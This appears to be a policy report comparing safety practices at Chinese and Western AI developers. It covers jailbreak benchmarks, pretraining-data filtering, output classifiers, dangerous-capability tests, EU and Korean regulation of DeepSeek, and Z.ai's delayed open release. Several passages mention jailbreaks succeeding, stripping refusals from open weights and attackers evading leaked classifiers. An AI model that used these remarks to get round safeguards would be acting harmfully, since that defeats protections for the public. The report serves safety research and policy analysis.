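Distance from the frontier is a more serious rival explanation. The top three companies have had to face new dangers first, while a company several months behind can watch what happens to them. Webster reports that several Chinese experts made this argument to him, and suggests that officials may feel they have time to block a dangerous open release. That could lead Chinese developers to do less testing now even if they cared just as much about the danger. Distance doesn't explain xAI, whose models have been close to the frontier.

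Leadership fits the xAI and Mistral cases better than nationality or form of release. Reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risks, and Grok's HarmBench score more than doubled without any change in xAI's country or form of release. But it is easy to find a story about a company's leaders that fits its results once they are known. A fairer test would be to record what leaders promise and fund before a model comes out, and see whether that predicts the model's results.

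### How far a few cases can go

In the HarmBench comparison, Mistral is the only Western open model and Qwen3.6-Max the only closed Chinese one, so one unusual company could produce either result. Eight models are too few to separate the effects of release mode and nationality, let alone size and leadership.

These examples are enough to rule out some general claims about nationality and release type. Qwen3.6-Max, from a Chinese developer, resists standard jailbreaks as well as the best American models, while the closed models Grok-4 and Doubao resist them poorly. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for the worst case before publishing its weights, although publishing them still meant losing control of the model.

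Whether a model is open or closed clearly matters more than its developer's nationality for what the developer can do about misuse after launch. For refusals and pre-launch testing, the individual developer seems to matter more than either.

Recent changes at Meta and Alibaba allow a better experiment. Researchers could try the same jailbreaks on Muse Spark 1.2 through Meta's service and on Muse Spark Open from the downloaded weights, then repeat the test after removing the refusals from the open version. They could do the same with the hosted and downloaded copies of Qwen 3.8 Max. Because each comparison would keep the company and underlying model the same, most of the remaining difference would come from the form of release.

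## Does secrecy at Western laboratories limit what Chinese developers can adopt?

The developer of a closed model withholds the weights but may still publish a lot about how it keeps the model safe. Chinese engineers can read what it publishes, but they can't see the data, test questions and monitoring tools it keeps private. If a safety practice depends on those, a Chinese company could copy everything public and still end up with a much weaker version.

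### What Western laboratories publish and keep back

Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Amazon has one, and *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how Amazon's staff applied it to a new model. Developers disclose most of their safety tests in model cards, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is a typical example.

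Some companies also publish rules for how a model should behave. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has a short list of content that its open model should not produce, such as hate speech and instructions for causing real-world harm. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out such rules at much greater length. Companies also publish research papers and a few tools, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4.

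Western laboratories withhold most of what an engineer would need to reproduce their results. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI trained gpt-oss with its latest safety datasets, which it has not released. The gpt-oss card describes OpenAI's private biology tests but omits the questions. OpenAI has also disclosed that its biology monitoring starts with a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation concerns biology, but outsiders can't inspect the classifier.

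In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that scores each document for hazardous content. They removed documents that scored above 0.939. Another company can't use that threshold without the classifier and the labelled examples behind it. The researchers also read samples of the flagged documents and judged that the classifier had chosen correctly, but an outsider can't learn from those judgments.

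The laboratories have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A collection of the most hazardous documents on the internet would help an attacker, and so would a copy of the classifier, which the attacker could practise evading.

### Two predictions

Some argue that secrecy limits adoption because Western laboratories publish the outline of a safety practice but keep private the parts that make it work. Others reply that many working methods are already public and some developers still don't use them, so money and motive must matter more than secrecy.

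If secrecy is the main obstacle to adopting Western safety methods, Chinese developers are probably using the methods that are fully public but not those published only in part. If the obstacle is a lack of money or motive, they are probably leaving fully public methods unused too. Both possibilities are hard to check because a developer may use a method without disclosing it.

### Filtering hazardous material from training data

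Because filtering should survive the removal of refusals, it would suit the open-weight models that most leading Chinese developers release.

The most complete public account of how to filter dual-use biology out of training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford. The team used one of Meta's models to extract a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, then used software to search the training data for those terms. In the strict version, they dropped every document containing two or more of the terms, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the data for the last stage of training, and put some ordinary biology back.

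O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered text. These models did as well on general tests as an unfiltered model, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related material. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The team released its code, data and models, and researchers can apply for access to the hazardous documents behind the word list.

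The classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training did. That share should be even lower for larger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while training computation depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of active parameters. Beam, an open-weight model from the American start-up Reflection AI, uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If the same proportion of documents needed a second look, the share for Beam would be about 0.83% × 6.9 / 23.4, or 0.25%.

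Anthropic's results were more modest. The filter cut a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its score above chance. Chen and colleagues also reported that when they added a second check, using the classifier that had done best on synthetic documents, the filter no longer reduced hazardous knowledge at all. Knowing this could save other teams from repeating the attempt. They did not say which Claude models, if any, Anthropic trained on filtered data. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's weapons filters to prepare the data for gpt-oss, and it has kept those filters private too.

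It is hard to tell whether any leading Chinese company filters its pretraining data for safety. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions filtering auto-generated and templated text out of the web data used for pretraining. Moonshot doesn't disclose Kimi K3's pretraining data in its model card, according to NVIDIA's *kimi k3*, a page for developers who want to run the model. Western reports can be vague as well. Google's description of data filtering for Gemma 4 concerns personal information and privacy. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) claims that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety.

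Chinese companies know how to filter training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods can serve censors, cites a 2024 *Financial Times* article on Chinese companies that remove "problematic" information and build keyword lists. The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter is also a keyword list. A team that already screens for separatism could add terms for pathogens without Anthropic's help, so secrecy is a poor explanation if Chinese developers don't filter for weapons.

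Chinese developers may doubt that filtering hazardous material out of training data is worth doing. The public experiments used small models, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone supplies in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. A crude filter also removes legitimate science. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *Second Key Update*, an addition to the *International AI Safety Report*, that limiting a model's capabilities can conflict with commercial goals. A company that wants to sell to biologists would have to weigh the loss of customers against the risk of harm to the public.

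### Screening what goes in and out of a hosted model

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed design for classifiers that block dangerous conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developer first writes a constitution, a description of what content to block and what to allow. A language model generates many examples from it. The developer uses these examples to train one classifier that checks users' messages and another that checks the model's answers as the model writes them. The paper includes a sample constitution.

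A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a stronger version that uses less compute. One classifier reads each answer together with the conversation around it, because an attacker can disguise a harmful answer so that it looks innocent by itself. A simple check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

Anthropic keeps its trained classifiers and its users' conversations private. The conversations may matter, since the second paper suggests that training data closer to real traffic could improve the results. But DeepSeek and Moonshot run popular services and have real traffic of their own. They would still need people who can recognise and label a dangerous step in a chemistry answer.

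Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, already screen their hosted models. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent study, tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with a filter and on another company's servers without one.

Chinese companies may have developed these filters independently of Anthropic. China's content rules gave them a reason to build filters in 2023, well before Anthropic published its design. The rules also influence what the filters look for, and a filter that catches discussion of Tiananmen may miss questions about nerve gas. A Chinese company that wanted to catch both could follow Anthropic's papers, so secrecy does not seem to be a serious obstacle to adopting this practice. Open release is a bigger obstacle, because someone who downloads the weights does not get the filter.

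### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Secrecy matters more for dangerous-capability testing, because a test depends on its questions. Some questions are public, such as the 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry that Amazon used to test Nova Premier. These multiple-choice questions come from WMDP, a benchmark that anyone can download. Amazon also ran "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a hazardous task.

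Public multiple-choice questions mostly measure what a model can recall. OpenAI's private tests also cover tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the practical skills that a novice in a laboratory would lack. If OpenAI published the questions, attackers would learn which problems matter most, and later models could be trained on the answers, which would invalidate the test.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI ran these tests on Chinese models including Moonshot's Kimi K2. Moonshot's engineers could learn from OpenAI's model card roughly how dangerous Kimi K2 was, but they could not run the same tests on Kimi K3.

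Chinese researchers have built substitutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covered seven kinds of risk in July 2025, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. The laboratory updated the report in February 2026. Zeng Yi's group in Beijing also wrote its own test questions and ran them on Western models. On the physical tasks in its *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), such as controlling robots, GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions at 9% and Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest at 69%.

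Both groups are research institutes. The companies' practices are much less clear, since DeepSeek has not published the results of its reported tests. A Chinese company that wanted a better biology test would have to pay specialists to write one or ask an institute for help. American secrecy makes that slower and more expensive, but a motivated enough company could still do it.

### What Chinese developers publish about safety

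Western laboratories could also learn from Chinese developers. Bengio and colleagues write that closed developers often adopt techniques and safeguards that first appeared in open models. Western engineers can borrow plenty from Chinese training reports, but little of it concerns safety. Reflection AI, by contrast, devoted about 40 pages of its *Beam Model Technical Report* to safety, including tests for weapons and loss of control.

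Alibaba's guard model, Qwen3Guard, is the main exception. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the team trained it on more than 1.19 million labelled examples. The team paired questions about making a bomb with questions about making a cake so that the model would not treat "make" as a dangerous word. They generated harmful answers with a Qwen model that had not been through post-training, because post-trained chatbots seldom write them.

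Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. To find the controversial cases, its developers trained a strict classifier and a lenient one on half of the data and ran both on the other half, then swapped the halves. They marked an example as controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. A company that installs Qwen3Guard can decide whether to block controversial content, which is useful for customers who answer to different regulators.

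Qwen3Guard's list of harms is also a compromise. It includes "politically sensitive topics", but defines them as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. An accurate account of Tiananmen should pass under that definition, though only a test would show whether it does. Biological and chemical weapons have no category of their own and presumably fall under violence. Qwen3Guard is therefore a general content filter, and a company worried about pathogens would need a more specialised one.

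Alibaba reports that the largest version beat its Western competitors at recognising harmful prompts in English. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 90.0, compared with 85.8 for WildGuard, an American model, and 79.4 for Llama Guard 3. But Alibaba used whichever setting scored better on each of the seven tests. The average would have been 86.2 with the strict setting throughout, or 86.3 with the lenient one. Both are only slightly above WildGuard's score and below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, which other researchers built on Alibaba's weights.

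The choice of setting mattered so much because the tests use different definitions of harmful content. On ToxicChat the lenient setting scored 82.8 and the strict one 68.9, while on Aegis the lenient setting scored 76.0 and the strict one 91.4. Both tests are American, so a Chinese developer who wanted to adopt a Western definition of harmful content would have to choose among several.

Alibaba also used Qwen3Guard as a grader in reinforcement learning and reports that this made a model safer without making it less helpful. Training reports usually leave out the safety grader, but Western developers can download this one.

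### Whether a shortage of chips reduces safety testing

People at Chinese laboratories also say they do limited safety testing because American export controls leave them short of computing power. Several told Graylin and colleagues that if the United States really cared about safety it would let them have more chips, because laboratories with few resources cut corners. This explanation is plausible, since the chips that run safety tests could be training the next model or serving customers, and engineers who spend months adapting a model to Huawei's hardware have less time for anything else.

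However, the three practices need very different amounts of computing power. Filtering takes so little that a shortage of chips can hardly explain its absence. Classifiers on a hosted model need more because they run on every conversation, and Anthropic redesigned its own partly to reduce that computation. Long tests of agents, or deliberately training a model to be dangerous as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, can use a lot of computing power, so the shortage is most believable as a reason for skipping those.

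There are other reasons to doubt that chip scarcity limits safety work. A laboratory that treats safety as a compliance matter would probably use extra chips to build a better model. Graylin describes the scarcity as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", since Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia chips that they access through partners abroad. xAI, which faces no export controls, scored below Z.ai and Alibaba on the Future of Life Institute's index.

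A better test would be to watch what a company does when it gets more chips. Moonshot has allegedly gained access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. If its next reports include the compute-heavy tests that earlier ones lacked, the chip shortage was probably a constraint. If Moonshot trains a larger model and tests it no more than before, its priorities are the better explanation for the missing tests.

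## Do foreign markets and foreign laws change what Chinese developers do?

A Chinese developer with access to good, publicly available safety methods still needs a reason to use them. Domestic rules mostly reward content control, so any other reason is most likely to come from foreign customers and regulators. They have prompted several changes to DeepSeek's chatbot, but these mainly concern privacy and consumer warnings, and most apply only in the places that demanded them.

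### Why a strict law can spread

In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel noticed that strict rules in one large market can raise standards elsewhere. He called this the California effect because other places had copied California's limits on car emissions. Sinopoli and Purnhagen (2017) quote his explanation that countries increasingly import and export "standards as well as goods".

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) applied the idea to the European Union, which can change how companies behave around the world without signing a treaty. The theory has five conditions. The market has to be large, and its regulators have to be able to enforce rules and willing to make them strict. The rules have to cover something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than investment. Companies also have to find it impractical to make different versions for different places.

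As an invented example, suppose a developer makes €20 million a year in Europe, and meeting a European rule costs €4 million. Applying the rule everywhere would also lose the developer €2 million of sales in other countries, for a total cost of €6 million. Keeping a second, laxer version for those countries would avoid the lost sales but cost €3 million, for a total of €7 million, so the developer applies the rule everywhere. If the second version cost only €100,000, the total would be €4.1 million, and the developer would sell the stricter product only in Europe. If the developer made just €3 million a year in Europe, it would do better to leave the European market, because complying would cost more than it makes there.

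### Hosted services and downloadable weights

The operator of a hosted chatbot can easily offer different versions in different countries. It can estimate a user's location from their IP address, then show a different notice, apply a different filter or refuse the connection. Changes made by retraining are harder to confine to one country because the operator would have to run a second model.

When a developer publishes a model's weights for download, everyone normally gets the same file. If the developer filters the training data or tests for weapons knowledge before release, users outside the EU benefit as much as users inside it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of open models mainly for this kind of work. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code covers both open and closed models and that, for open models, it emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation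 and telling the businesses that build on the model about its risks.

But Europe has less leverage over a model that is free to download. The developer earns nothing directly from it and couldn't recall existing copies even if ordered to. A developer could also exclude Europeans in its licence, knowing that many would download the model anyway.

Bradford's conditions therefore suggest that developers will respond to rules about notices and personal data by making separate versions of a chatbot for different countries. Rules about testing before release, if developers obey them, should change the model for users everywhere.

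### How much Chinese developers need foreign customers

Foreign customers are becoming more important to most Chinese laboratories. Graylin and colleagues report that text chatbots and general assistants earn little in China, where people are much more willing to pay for video generation. Foreign demand now drives growth, and a rising share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad, although Graylin and colleagues don't give a percentage. Z.ai also sells through American cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

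Plans to sell abroad already affect who owns some Chinese AI companies. China's central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, but Graylin and colleagues found that firms planning to expand overseas often resist because state ownership can count against them there.

DeepSeek is an exception. Its chatbot is free, and by July 2026 the company was partly state-owned, had no conventional business model and owed part of its valuation to expected state support. The best-documented regulatory cases all involve DeepSeek, so they may understate how far a company such as Z.ai would go to keep its foreign customers.

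### DeepSeek's privacy cases in South Korea and Europe

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, and privacy regulators soon asked what it did with users' data. In *DeepSeek One Year Later*, Christakis and Raj (2026) found that the company treated South Korea and Europe very differently.

| | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Admitted on 31 January that it had overlooked Korean law | Told Italy on 29 January that EU privacy law did not apply to it |
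| Local representative | Late February | 28 May |
| Option to keep prompts out of training | 17 March | Still missing in January 2026 |
| Outcome | App returned to stores on 28 April | Italy's ban still in force in January 2026 |

The Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that DeepSeek said it used Volcano to deal with security weaknesses and improve the service. The regulator considered sending the prompts unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped on 10 April. It also introduced age checks and wrote a privacy policy in Korean with a section specific to the country. But when downloads resumed, the regulator had not yet verified that DeepSeek had deleted the prompts already sent, according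 to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

DeepSeek told Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, that it had never entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and had removed its app from Italian stores. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) found that existing users could still log in through the website, and it banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. The ban came two days after the authority's first letter to DeepSeek.

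DeepSeek eventually made some changes for Europe. It added a European section to its privacy policy in mid-February, and it appointed an EU representative one week after the Greek authority ordered it to, which is good evidence that the order caused the appointment. But the policy DeepSeek (2026) published a year later still says the company stores personal data in China, which was one of Italy's main objections.

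Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons why DeepSeek treated Korea and Europe differently. The Korean regulator had a reputation for severity, having once ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korea had stricter rules on local representatives. Korea may also have been a more valuable market to DeepSeek than any single European country. The second reason is weak because Korea strengthened those rules in April, after DeepSeek had appointed its representative. DeepSeek also had fewer than 200 employees when it launched R1, so overwork may explain some of the European delay, but it doesn't explain why the company denied that EU law applied.

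Berlin's data protection commissioner tried another approach in June 2025 by notifying Apple and Google that the DeepSeek app was illegal content. Both companies left the app in their German app stores. The commissioner had relied on the rules for transferring data out of the EU. Christakis and Raj think this was probably the wrong legal ground, since those rules don't cover data that a foreign company collects directly from European users.

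DeepSeek may have met one Korean demand in other countries too. *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, by the blogger cncsmonster, quotes a clause in DeepSeek's general terms that lets users opt out of training by switching off "Improve the model for everyone". If Europeans also have this setting, the gap in the table has closed, and an option that DeepSeek added during the Korean investigation is now available far beyond Korea. But ChatGPT has a setting with the same name, so DeepSeek may instead have copied a competitor.

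### Italy's case about hallucinations

DeepSeek was much more cooperative in a second Italian case. In June 2025 the country's competition authority, which also protects consumers, began investigating whether DeepSeek did enough to warn people that its chatbot can make things up. DeepSeek negotiated for months and offered commitments, and the authority closed the case that December without finding an infringement.

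The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) describes the Italian version as the chatbot's first country-specific one. DeepSeek agreed to show warnings in Italian to anyone who has an Italian internet address or writes in Italian. When a reporter checked in January 2026, the Italian site already had a longer warning than the English one. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, adds that DeepSeek promised an extra notice in conversations about sensitive subjects such as law, medicine and money. These changes are cheap, and DeepSeek could limit them to Italian users, much like the €100,000 version in the example above.

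DeepSeek also promised to make its models hallucinate less. According to GALA, the company said it would filter its pretraining data carefully, use specialised question-and-answer pairs and reinforcement learning in post-training, and let the chatbot look things up in reputable sources. It would make little sense to change pretraining and post-training for Italian users alone, so those changes could improve the model for everyone, including people who download the weights.

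However, DeepSeek would probably have done much of this work anyway. It had told the authority earlier in the case that it was already improving its training data and using retrieval, and every developer wants more accurate answers. Fang Liang of Concordia AI told the reporter that the interface changes were relatively easy, while the technical improvements were harder to guarantee.

AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reports that the authority also obtained commitments from France's Mistral and from NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. A Chinese and a French developer now show Italians similar warnings because the same regulator pursued both. Shared research played no visible part in this small convergence.

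The two Italian cases also weaken the idea that the value of the market explains DeepSeek's behaviour, since the market was the same in both. The competition authority asked mainly for cheap changes and could fine DeepSeek up to €10 million if it broke its promises. The privacy authority objected to storing data in China, which would cost much more to change. By the time of the competition case, DeepSeek had also had several months to find European lawyers.

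### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

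The European Commission says companies that sign the code of practice to show compliance can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories. By early 2026, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed.

But Meta had also declined, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so refusing to sign is not unique to Chinese companies. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, but they can try to show compliance in other ways. If a Chinese developer published a risk assessment written for the Commission, that would be better evidence of European influence than a signature.

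The documents that Chinese developers are known to publish don't show that foreign markets or laws change what these developers do. The European section of DeepSeek's privacy policy covers personal data and doesn't mention the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish detailed technical reports, but they were already doing so in 2024, before the Act's duties for their models began.

The Commission's powers are too new for the lack of a clear example to mean much. The first enforcement case against an open Chinese model would be a much better test of the Brussels effect than anything that has happened to DeepSeek. If the Commission told Moonshot to test its next Kimi model for biological risks before release, Moonshot could not run the test for Europeans only, so obeying would change its practice everywhere. But Moonshot could also deny that the law applied, as DeepSeek did in Italy.

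### What corporate buyers and cloud companies ask for

Business customers could demand safety work even where no law requires it. But American buyers such as DoorDash told Congress that they chose Chinese models for performance and cost, and DoorDash added its own guardrails.

A cloud company has more leverage than a single customer because it decides which models to offer. Amazon, for instance, could refuse to list a model until Z.ai supplied biology test results. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai's models are on AWS but doesn't mention any safety conditions.

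Foreign hosting can also remove the customer's main worry without any effort by the developer. If an American company runs Z.ai's GLM on American servers, its prompts don't have to go to China, so one of the main objections to DeepSeek's app doesn't apply. A buyer who cares mostly about where the data goes therefore has little reason to ask Z.ai to change anything.

### When compliance earns nothing

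Many governments, including those of Australia, Taiwan, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic, have restricted DeepSeek on official devices. Microsoft barred its employees from using it. These restrictions are often based on something DeepSeek can't change. The Czech cybersecurity agency, for example, cited China's National Intelligence Law, from which DeepSeek can't exempt itself. A ban based on a company's home country doesn't give the company a reason to correct faults in its product, because correcting them won't end the ban. South Korea let the public app return after DeepSeek made its changes, but kept the chatbot off government devices.

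Christakis and Raj conclude that the Brussels effect has largely failed with DeepSeek. Downloads of its models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, while regulators were investigating its app. They cite Microsoft's estimates that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 43% in Russia and 18% in Ethiopia, but low shares in Europe and North America. In several of these countries American services are restricted or expensive, and some Chinese phones come with DeepSeek installed. The company can therefore reach many people without satisfying European regulators.

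These figures are weaker evidence against Bradford's theory than they seem. The privacy regulators acted against the app, so there was little reason to expect downloads of the weights to fall. Europeans also have plenty of other chatbots, which may explain DeepSeek's low share in Europe better than the bans do. Users of a free chatbot in Ethiopia bring in little money, so they can't replace a European bank as a customer for a company that needs revenue. Developers that depend on sales abroad could therefore still respond as Bradford predicted.

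Chinese law limits how developers can respond to foreign markets and laws. They already face content rules at home and may soon face export controls. Draft controls that the government published in October 2026 would restrict exports of the core technology of some very large models, and of models that rank in the world's top ten on measures including performance, usage and safety. The Straits Times reports that deploying such a model overseas would count as an export, while letting foreigners use it through an app or online service would not. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

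If the draft becomes law as written, a Chinese developer could find it easier to serve Europeans from its own servers than through Amazon. That would keep its filters and monitoring in place, but if the servers were in China, European users' data would go there too. A developer might avoid this by owning servers abroad, which could qualify it for an automatic licence under the draft. Alibaba could probably afford such servers more easily than Moonshot or Z.ai.

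## Are Chinese developers adopting Western safety procedures or only their form?

Italian and Korean regulators got DeepSeek to add warnings and privacy settings but not, as far as we know, to test for severe risks. Chinese companies have nevertheless adopted several procedures that Western companies used first. They have signed a safety pledge, held back a model's weights for extra checks and set up a department for catastrophic risks. A company might copy such a procedure because it works, because someone powerful expects it, or because it makes the company look responsible. Sociologists have studied this kind of copying in schools, hospitals and firms since the 1970s, and we can check their theories' predictions.

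### Why organisations copy each other

Competition makes organisations in the same field more alike, since inefficient firms fail. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that three other pressures also make them alike, whether or not this makes them more efficient. They called this process institutional isomorphism.

| Pressure | When it should be strongest | What we would expect to see here |
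|---|---|---|
| Coercive: powerful organisations demand or expect a practice | A company depends on one organisation for money, supplies or permission | Practice changes around the time a government acts, and companies under the same regulator change together |
| Mimetic: companies copy those they think successful | Nobody knows which methods work, or the goals are vague | Companies borrow the names and layout of procedures at OpenAI or Anthropic, even where they fit badly |
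| Normative: professionals share a view of what a proper organisation does | Staff have similar training and belong to the same networks | Practice follows people and expert groups, and can go beyond what the law requires |

All three conditions hold to some extent in Chinese AI. Developers need the state's permission to launch a chatbot, nobody has a proven way to control a very capable model, and Chinese and Western researchers read and cite each other's work.

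John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a less flattering possibility in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations adopt some policies because society expects them, and when such a policy gets in the way of the work, managers keep it but let staff carry on as before, which is called policy-practice decoupling. Meyer and Rowan predicted that these organisations would keep their goals vague, avoid inspection and rely on everyone's good faith.

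Patricia Bromley and Powell (2012) later pointed out a different gap, in which an organisation follows its policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. A developer that announces a safety review and never holds it is decoupled in Meyer and Rowan's sense. If it holds the review but misses the main flaw, it has the gap Bromley and Powell describe. The public sees an unsafe model in both cases, so we can't tell which happened from the model's test results alone.

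### The pledge of December 2024

The seventeen Chinese signatories promised to red-team their models, be open about what the models can do, and create internal structures for safety. Western companies had promised much the same at the Seoul summit seven months earlier. Singer found similar commitments and some identical language in the two texts, and concludes that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese ones directly. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit.

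The Chinese pledge omits the central part of the Seoul text, in which companies agreed to set red lines for dangerous capabilities and say what they would do if a model reached one. It has more on securing data and infrastructure, and includes a line on open-source models. Singer suggests red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to encourage the industry. This fits Meyer and Rowan's theory well, since the drafters left out the promise most likely to stop a launch.

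Developers can also easily keep the promise to red-team without testing for catastrophic risks. The China Media Project points out that writing test questions for China's content standard counts as red-teaming, so a developer could keep the promise by testing how its chatbot answers questions about Taiwan. That standard had been in preparation since February 2024, so the companies knew about it when they signed.

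Professional networks don't resolve the ambiguity either. Two scientists who contributed to the content standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and his Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan, so the same experts can evidently work on catastrophic risk with foreign colleagues and on political content at home.

The pressure to sign the pledge probably came from within China, although the wording came largely from abroad. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, announced the pledge, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort. Singer notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations and pledge, from 2019 and 2020, became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Signing required almost nothing of a company, and one that expected the new pledge to lead to rules as well had a good reason to sign early.

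There is little sign that developers' safety work changed after the pledge. Chinese developers publish few safety results, despite the promise of openness. CAICT later tested coding models from three signatories and, according to ChinAI, rated most of them as medium or high risk. Nobody ran the same tests before the pledge, so we can't say whether the models had improved. But testing the signatories' products and publishing poor results suggests that the organiser wanted more than a ceremony.

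### The Shanghai framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in 2025, includes the red lines missing from the pledge. Assessors using it consider where a model runs, who might cause harm with it and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a model that can troubleshoot work on a pathogen is more dangerous if a malicious user can run it privately than if its developer monitors every conversation.

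The framework sets two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities in their policies, so the resemblance extends to how the framework is supposed to work.

The Shanghai laboratory that wrote the framework has used it in its own work more than once. In the first round of tests, in July 2025, no model crossed a red line. But the researchers were mostly assessing other organisations' models, and a bad result would not have obliged Alibaba or DeepSeek to do anything.

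No commercial laboratory in China appears to have said publicly that it uses this framework to make launch decisions. Z.ai comes closest, because it worked with Concordia AI to write a separate framework for open-weight models. This looks like normative pressure, with a specialist organisation passing ideas from a research institute to a company. To show that these ideas affect its launch decisions, Z.ai would have to publish a threshold and a model's result against it. It did neither in the model card for *GLM-5.3*, even though it delayed that release for safety reasons.

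### What Z.ai did during the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August. Between those dates, it limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, it had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and it screened requests and monitored the model's work.

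Z.ai described those protections on the day of the announcement, so they aren't evidence of what it did in the following two weeks. It says it used the time for a further safety evaluation. The model card contains no findings from that evaluation and no list of changes.

The model card released with the weights lists exactly the same results on hacking tests as Z.ai reported on 14 August. Either the extra work didn't change the model's hacking skills, or Z.ai didn't repeat the tests on the version it released.

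Z.ai may have concentrated on refusals instead. In a Hugging Face discussion, *More refusals than 5.2*, one user complains that the new model refuses more often than its predecessor, and in the same language as Claude. This is a single anecdote, and Anthropic's tests are better evidence of how robust the refusals were. In those tests, simple techniques usually got past the safeguards.

American companies restrict their most capable cyber models in a similar way at first, but they don't follow the restriction with a public download.

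| | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest cyber models |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the restricted functions | Selected partners and verified users | Organisations that register, and that Anthropic vets |
| How long the restriction lasts | About two weeks for the weights | No planned end |
| Whether the developer can withdraw access | Only on its own service | Yes |

Once the weights were public, the "trusted access" programme could protect only functions that Z.ai had kept separate from the weights. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people would modify or use the model.

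A two-week delay could help defenders repair their software, but it gives them little time. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai had listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, or about nine per project. Volunteers maintain many such projects, and they would have only two weeks to fix the flaws even if they learned of them on the first day.

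Imitation explains the form of Z.ai's release quite well. The Standard noted that Z.ai's promise to widen access gradually echoed the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme to give selected organisations access to Mythos. Z.ai also offered to audit open-source projects, and OpenAI had already planned free scans for some non-commercial ones. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI called the result "a kind of 'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics". He also said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. He is well placed to know, but Concordia isn't neutral because it had worked with Z.ai on its framework.

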